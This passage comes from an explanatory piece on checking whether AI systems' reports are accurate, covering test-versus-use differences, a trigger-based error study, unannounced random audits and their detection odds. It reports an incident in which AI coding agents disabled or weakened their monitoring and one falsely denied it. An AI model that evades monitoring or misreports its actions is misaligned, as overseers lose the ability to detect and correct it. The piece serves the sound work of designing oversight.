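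These experiments mostly show what models can do under instructions or in artificial situations, and don't measure any product's error rate. The problem is probably less serious for a plate reader, which receives only photographs of cars, than for a general-purpose model that can read the instructions and files around its task. But even a simple image classifier can behave differently in tests if all the test photographs share some feature that those in actual use lack.

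A system may also fail only on a cue that no test contains. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the question. The researchers could usually recover the right answer from the models' internal activity, but a tester who saw only the answers and never used that name would have recorded none of these errors.

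### An agent that denied what it had done

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, had disabled or weakened monitoring meant to catch them misbehaving. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of them then denied doing so. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents were doing routine coding tasks and that the reason for their behaviour is still unknown.

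The denial was a false report about the agent's surroundings. People can check whether somebody has changed a monitoring system, and OpenAI must have had some evidence besides the agent's word to know that the denial was false. The agent may have been concealing what it did, or it may have lost track of its earlier actions. Either way, the denial would have misled a user who relied on it, but the two explanations call for different remedies.

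A single false denial doesn't show how often agents' reports about their own actions are wrong. To estimate that, OpenAI would need to compare a random sample of such reports with records that the agents can't change. The incident shows why the agents must not be able to change those records. Once an agent has weakened a monitor, the absence of alarms is no longer good evidence that nothing went wrong, so a false report from that period is harder to detect.

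### Unannounced checks of real use

Researchers from West Virginia University found evidence of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests when they measured its cars' exhaust in ordinary driving on the road. Users of an AI system can similarly check reports it makes in real use, without giving it any sign beforehand that they will do so.

The safest way is to choose the cases at random after the system has reported. Suppose software reports whether rooms in an office building are empty. At random moments, after the software has reported, a guard opens the door and looks. Nothing in the input could have shown that a check was coming, so the checked reports are a fair sample of all reports, even if the software behaves differently in tests. If the guard finds no errors, the formula for a record without errors gives a limit on the error rate in real use.

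Random checks also have a good chance of exposing repeated false reports. If the owner checks a share *q* of all reports, and *k* of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

If the owner checks 5 percent of reports at random, the chance of catching at least one false report is about 95 percent when there are 60 false reports, but only 23 percent when there are five. Random checks can therefore miss a system that makes false reports only in rare situations, and they can't reveal anything about situations that haven't arisen yet.

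The sample also has to come from all the reports, not just those that are easy to check. If the guard has keys to only a fifth of the rooms, and the software can tell which ones, its record in those rooms may be weak evidence of its accuracy in the others. In the vault, if the owner could check only by looking at the camera picture again, a simulator would pass every check, even if the checks were unannounced and on random nights.

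Developers can build tests from incidents in real use. OpenAI did this and found that models that improved on the tests also behaved more safely in use. Such tests are probably harder for models to recognise, because the cases really happened. OpenAI also uses a monitor that reviews the whole course of a model's work and can pause the model until the user has looked at the work. A check made days later would estimate the error rate just as well, but it would come too late for a user who had already acted on a false report.
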